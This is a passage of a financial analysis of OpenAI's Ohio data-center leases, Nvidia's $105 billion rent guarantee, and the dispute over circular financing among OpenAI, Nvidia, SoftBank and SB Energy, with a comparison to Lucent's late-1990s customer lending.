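The revenue OpenAI needs depends on how much of its income it can spend on computing and how much of its computing is in Ohio. Both calculations below assume Ohio accounts for half of OpenAI's computing bill, the same as the campus's share of Nvidia's 16 gigawatts.

| Assumption | Ohio's share of revenue | Revenue needed once the campus is finished |
|---|---|---|
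| OpenAI spends half its revenue on computing | 25% | About $280 billion to $350 billion a year |
| OpenAI spends 80% of its revenue on computing | 40% | About $180 billion to $220 billion a year |

If OpenAI spent half its revenue on computing, it would have money left for staff, marketing and a profit. Spending 80% would probably leave little or no profit, and OpenAI could keep that up only while investors were willing to wait for one. Either share would be a big improvement on 2025, when OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion, about a third more than its entire revenue.

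The result is sensitive to how much of OpenAI's computing the Ohio campus provides. If it provided only a third, OpenAI would be paying for more capacity elsewhere, and the first requirement would rise to between $425 billion and $520 billion.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 24% to 38% a year to get from $50 billion to the range in the table by late 2032. That is slower than in the past year, when revenue nearly tripled, but very few companies of this size have sustained that rate for six years. In the July presentation, OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $36 billion this year and $350 billion in 2030, which would meet both requirements in the table two years early.

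The forecast for 2026 looks realistic. OpenAI earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, so it needs $13.6 billion in the fourth quarter, only a little more than it would earn at its September rate. The forecast of $350 billion for 2030 is less credible. It would require growth of about 77% a year for four years, and OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, possibly this one, so it had an incentive to look like a good tenant.

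*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a landlord, who needs to know how much money reaches the tenant.

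### Cash and the share offering

OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, including the $110 billion announced in February. In November it received another $11 billion and could add up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If investors provided all of this money, including the possible $9 billion, OpenAI would have had about $167 billion to cover its spending from the start of 2026.

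That is not enough for its own plan. The July presentation forecasts negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, meaning OpenAI expects to spend that much more cash than it takes in. Even with the money raised so far, OpenAI would be about $111 billion short. The forecast also stops in 2030, before OpenAI has to pay for the last Ohio buildings and their chips.

A share offering is the obvious way to fill the gap. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June, and some executives and investors expected it to happen this fall, but the company has since put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the current funding round's $1.25 trillion valuation, $111 billion would be about 9% of the company, so OpenAI could raise it without giving up control. If the valuation fell by two-thirds, OpenAI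 would have to sell more than a quarter of the company to raise the same amount.

Investors in the offering will see very little on OpenAI's balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) notes that the company had no debt in June and was spending only $46 million a quarter on capital equipment, because partners own most of what it uses. The Ohio leases will change that, because US accounting rules require a tenant to record the present value of a lease when it begins. At a 7% discount rate, the 17 leases would add about $207 billion of obligations between 2028 and 2032, less whatever OpenAI had paid off by then. Someone buying shares in 2027 would find these obligations only in the notes to the accounts.

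### The case that OpenAI is overcommitted

OpenAI has committed to far more computing than its business can pay for. AIStockWire's $730 billion tally excludes data center leases. Adding about $390 billion of rent in Ohio and $37 billion in Milam County brings the total to about $1.16 trillion, or 23 years of revenue at September's rate. Even OpenAI's optimistic revenue forecast doesn't cover its computing costs. If revenue grew steadily from $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, nearly $100 billion less than the planned spending on computing and infrastructure.

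Higher sales have not reduced OpenAI's losses so far. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Part of the growth came from aggressive price cuts, which OpenAI may not be able to reverse while it has strong competitors. In August, its new advertising business was on track to earn $1 billion in a year, which would cover less than three weeks of rent on the finished Ohio campus.

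OpenAI's finances look worse next to Anthropic's. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, against minus 109% for OpenAI. Anthropic's signed computing contracts total $671.5 billion, or about ten years of revenue at that quarter's pace. OpenAI's equal about 18 years of its revenue, not counting the leases. Anthropic counts some partner sales that OpenAI leaves out, but that difference alone would not turn a loss larger than OpenAI's revenue into a profit.

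OpenAI may be able to cancel some of the contracts, which makes this argument weaker than the total suggests. AIStockWire found no public information on the cancellation terms for $688 billion of them, so the firm commitment could be much smaller than the total or nearly as large. The Ohio leases are among the harder ones to get out of, because OpenAI's parent company guarantees them and would have to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia paid.

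### The case that OpenAI is short of computing power

OpenAI's business has grown fastest when it has had better models to sell, and it needs computers to build and run those models. Greg Brockman, its president, said growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after GPT-5.6 Sol launched in June. OpenAI is also now selling businesses AI agents, which can work on a task for hours and use far more computing than a short chat. Without enough computing capacity, a company has to turn customers away or delay its next model.

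OpenAI is also still buying computing capacity. In November, three months after leasing 17 buildings in Ohio, it signed a contract with TensorWave for 457 megawatts, about the capacity of one of those buildings. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't think it has too much capacity. Its competitors are buying as well. Anthropic signed or expanded $245 billion of computing contracts after June, by AIStockWire's count, and its profit margin suggests that an AI company can earn enough to pay for them.

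OpenAI plans for years of spending more cash than it takes in, but its margins are improving. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by 49% and costs by 24%. At those rates, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year. That is too optimistic as a forecast, but a fast-growing company's finances can change quickly, and OpenAI has more than a year before the first Ohio rent is due.

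The evidence of a shortage in 2026 is convincing, but the campus will not ease it until 2028. That evidence supports building the first 800 megawatts much more strongly than the last few gigawatts, which OpenAI will need only if demand keeps growing for another six years. Nvidia has been more cautious than OpenAI, since it has yet to back the later buildings.

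## The dispute over circular financing

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and $110 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which are also OpenAI's suppliers or landlords. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's money or credit helps its own customers buy its products. The label fits OpenAI's fundraising better than the Ohio lease, which Nvidia has guaranteed but has so far put little cash into. Nvidia's current profits could cover the guarantee, so the bigger worry is that a slump in AI would hurt Nvidia, OpenAI, SoftBank and SB Energy at once.

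### Money and credit among the four companies

| From | To | Amount | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | Cash for shares | Invested by July |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $30 billion in this year's funding round | Cash for shares | Announced in February |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | $3 billion | Cash for shares | Half paid |
| SoftBank and OpenAI | SB Energy | $500 million each | Cash for shares | Announced in January |
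| SB Energy | OpenAI | Worth $5.5 billion in June | Equity, as warrants that reduce OpenAI's rent | Issued |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | About $390 billion over 20 years | Purchase, as rent | Signed; due from 2028 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $150 billion to $200 billion per generation of equipment in the first nine buildings | Purchase | Planned from 2028 |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | At least $50 million | Purchase of software and services | Committed through 2028 |
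| Nvidia | SB Energy | Up to $105 billion | Contingent promise | Signed; takes effect from 2028 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Whatever Nvidia pays on its guarantees | Contingent promise | Signed |

SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares in late 2025, according to Axios, so it will profit from the campus through rent and its OpenAI shares but not through chip sales.

OpenAI's accounts show roughly how much of its spending its suppliers pay for. In the third quarter, revenue covered about 48 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent, and the other 52 cents came from money it had raised. The cash OpenAI held in January and the money it has raised this year total about $158 billion. Nvidia provided 19% of that, or about 10 cents of each dollar spent. Adding SoftBank and Amazon brings the share to about 36 cents, assuming OpenAI receives everything they promised.

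Nvidia could get its money back as sales. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would book $30 billion of revenue and still own the shares. At a gross margin of 73%, the equipment would cost about $8 billion to make. If Nvidia had no other buyer for it, Nvidia would in effect be getting the shares for that $8 billion. But while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, selling to OpenAI means giving up a cash sale to another customer.

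### The critics' argument

Critics first point out that OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) describes Nvidia's guarantee as a substitute for that rating, since the guarantee ends once OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating. The contract supports this reading, because SB Energy agreed to the leases only if Nvidia backed them.

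In return for Nvidia's credit, the campus must use Nvidia's chips. This requirement is the reason for the concern Hong reported that Nvidia is paying to create demand for its own chips.

The chip sales then support Nvidia's profits and share price, which make its next guarantee more credible. Kress said in August that AI labs would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). On Nvidia's latest forecast, that would be about $185 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of only about $118 billion and other costs to pay. The labs can therefore buy that much equipment only if investors, lenders or cloud companies provide much of the money.

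Nvidia's profits also depend on the value of its investments. In the six months to July, it recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies, 17% of its pre-tax profit, according to its quarterly report. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. When investors value those labs more highly, Nvidia reports more profit even if its chip sales stay the same.

The last part of the argument is that OpenAI's collapse would cause losses at the other companies in the deal. Nvidia would lose a major customer and its $30 billion of OpenAI shares just as claims came in on its guarantee. SB Energy would lose almost all its rent, and SoftBank would lose money on both OpenAI and SB Energy. State of AI adds that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts.

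The critics' most serious point is that Nvidia has tied many of its assets and promises to the same outcome, so if one fails, the others give it little protection. A supplier can still sensibly use its credit to win sales, as long as its customers eventually pay from their own earnings.

### Nvidia's defense

Jensen Huang made the original case for the deal as Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned on 12 November, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), and Kress now has to defend the deal. In August she acknowledged that some people would call Nvidia's support for AI labs circular financing, but said the company saw it differently.

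Nvidia denied the charge of circular financing in its August announcement, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but it doesn't address the critics' objection that SB Energy could not borrow enough against OpenAI's promise alone. Some of the money OpenAI uses for rent may also come from investors, including Nvidia.

Nvidia also stresses that its promise is capped, applies only after a default and shrinks over time. These limits reduce what it could lose, but they do not make the arrangement less circular.

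Nvidia's best argument is that it already has more demand than it can meet. Huang said in August that supply would limit Nvidia's growth to 70% next year, and that demand was much greater. If OpenAI bought fewer chips in 2027, another customer would probably take them, so Nvidia has little need to create artificial demand today. The argument is weaker for the Ohio campus, because the first chips arrive there in 2028 and OpenAI may still be buying replacements in the 2040s.

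Kress also argues that demand is broad. She said companies outside the largest cloud providers would make up about half of Nvidia's data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). She also said venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, with about 70% of it, or about $280 billion, going to computing. Nvidia is therefore far from the only company putting money into AI, but investors are paying for a large amount of computing before customers do.

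Nvidia compares securing the Ohio site to reserving memory chips and factory capacity. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that its commitments for such supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. The comparison explains why Nvidia wants the site but understates the risk. Nvidia can use memory in products for any customer, and 96% of the supply commitments it reported in July fall due by January 2029. It is backing the Ohio buildings for 20 years, and few companies could use them.

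Kress says that independent lenders still judge each deal on its merits and that Nvidia is not making loans. She was describing Nvidia's deals with smaller cloud companies, in which it promises to pay for a minimum amount of capacity and takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. Lenders to the Ohio project have less reason to examine OpenAI closely, because Nvidia has promised to cover much of any loss they suffer.

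Some analysts were reassured in August. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told Estrada that Nvidia's results had helped ease concerns about financing and balance sheets, but he was responding to strong earnings and forecasts, not to the terms of the Ohio guarantee. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw the $500 billion plan for outside financing as a move away from lending by Nvidia itself, according to State of AI. Traders at Wells Fargo expected Nvidia to remain involved, and Nvidia signed the $105 billion guarantee a week later.

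### How large a loss Nvidia could bear

Nvidia's operating income was $63.7 billion in the quarter to July, or $66.6 billion before share-based pay and other costs that it does not assign to its divisions. Operating income rose to $77.5 billion in the quarter to October, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). The $105 billion cap equals about four months of operating income at that rate.

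In the six months to July, Nvidia earned $118 billion, but its operations brought in only $74.4 billion of cash, partly because customers owed it more and its profit included unrealized gains on shares it owned. At that pace, its operations would take eight or nine months to bring in $105 billion. Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July, so it would have to borrow, sell other investments or cut payments to shareholders if the full amount fell due at once.

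Nvidia isn't building up a reserve for that possibility. It spent $88 billion in the same six months on share buybacks, dividends and stakes in other companies, and borrowed $25 billion. In September its board authorized another $150 billion of buybacks, which Nvidia can stop at any time.

Its other commitments are much larger than the Ohio guarantee:

| Commitment | July 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
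| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Cloud services, leases, investments and equipment for Nvidia itself | $87 billion | No separate update |
| Cloud capacity and leases to support customers | $56 billion | No separate update |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | $108.5 billion | $118 billion |

The first two rows make up the $366 billion of commitments Nvidia reported for itself in July. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. That figure probably excludes the guarantees, since the other rows already add up to $533 billion. Including them would bring the total to about $658 billion, or two years of operating income.

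That total greatly overstates the risk. Most of the money buys components that Nvidia can sell, and Nvidia can cancel or change some orders. Its investments buy shares that may keep their value. Its commitments to customers' cloud capacity shrink as other companies use that capacity, and it pays on the guarantees only after a default.

The example below shows what a severe slump might cost. The loss rates are invented.

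| Item | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantee | OpenAI leaves all nine buildings and each recovers two-thirds of a $12 billion minimum value | $36 billion |
| Other guarantees | Nvidia pays in full | $13 billion |
| $36 billion of cloud capacity for customers | Half goes unused | $18 billion |
| Supply commitments | A fifth of the spending is wasted | $78 billion |
| OpenAI shares | Worthless | $30 billion |
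| Total | | $175 billion |

Nvidia could cover this loss with about seven months of operating income at October's rate. If the slump also cut its income by two-thirds, Nvidia would need about 20 months. In this example, the supply commitments would cost Nvidia more than twice as much as the Ohio guarantee. The two losses might not coincide, because most of the current supply commitments fall due before the last guaranteed building opens.

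Nvidia's other guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter, judging by the totals in International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Kress said the company would remain selective about future financing.

### The telecom comparison

Critics of supplier financing often point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers lent money to young phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers by 2000. Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. Many of the borrowers went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the customers.

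| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees for customers | About $8.1 billion | Up to $118 billion, all guarantees |
| Annual revenue | About $34 billion | About $424 billion, including this quarter's forecast |
| Customer support as a share of revenue | 24% | 28% |
| Customer support compared with profit | More than six years' profit | Less than six months' profit |

Nvidia's guarantees are slightly larger than Lucent's commitments as a share of revenue. Adding the nearly $50 billion Nvidia has invested in AI labs brings its total to 40% of revenue. Nvidia's support is also concentrated, with 89% of its guarantees depending on OpenAI, and it lasts much longer than a typical equipment loan.

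The biggest difference between Nvidia and Lucent is profit. Lucent earned little more than $1 billion in its 2000 financial year, so even moderate losses on its loans were dangerous. Nvidia earned $183 billion in the first nine months of this financial year. Its customers also seem to be paying on time, since they owed it about 60 days' worth of sales in July.

Nvidia's promise also works differently from Lucent's. Lucent lent customers money to buy its equipment, which could inflate its sales immediately. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless internet company that went bankrupt in 2001, and a court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need. Nvidia's guarantee covers buildings, and OpenAI will decide how many chips to put in them and when.

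Demand is the hardest part to compare. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than they could use, while AI companies are short of computing power today. But telecom executives also expected years of rapid growth, and internet traffic did keep growing after the crash. Many of their companies failed because the revenue came too late to repay their debts. The same could happen to OpenAI even if there is eventually enough demand to use the whole Ohio campus.

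### Credit markets and regulators

Bond investors took the risk seriously before the deal was signed. After the July reports, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial that Gerut quotes. Under a standard assumption about how much bondholders would recover, the higher price implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year, which is still low but double the earlier level.

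Birmingham also argued that investors saw the smaller August guarantee as a sign of weaker demand, not lower risk. But the share price was close to a record high on the day of the signing, which suggests otherwise.

The guarantee could roughly quadruple the debt that depends on Nvidia's credit, if lenders provided $105 billion on top of the $33.4 billion Nvidia owed in July. An investor who held Nvidia's bonds, its shares and SB Energy's debt would be exposed to the same companies through all three.

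The Ohio debt alone is probably too small to threaten the financial system. SB Energy might borrow about $126 billion for the campus over several years, roughly 1% of the US corporate bond market. A wider crisis would require many AI projects to fail together, which is possible because they depend on the same few customers and on Nvidia's equipment.

A decision by US regulators may make it easier to spread such debt among investors. In July, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that certain data center debt falls outside a rule adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, Hong reported. The rule requires companies that package loans for investors to keep part of the risk, usually 5%. Without it, a firm that arranges the debt can pass on all the risk, so it has less reason to check whether the tenant can pay.

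Falling share prices could spread losses faster than the guarantee would. Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion of market value in the seven weeks to 20 November, about 25 times the cap on its Ohio guarantee, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026). Tangermann pointed to Nvidia's own troubles and to investors' doubts about whether the debt behind the AI boom would pay off.

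The SEC is investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Dina. Press reports have highlighted a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, which removed Singapore from its published figures, but they have not linked the investigation to Nvidia's customer financing.
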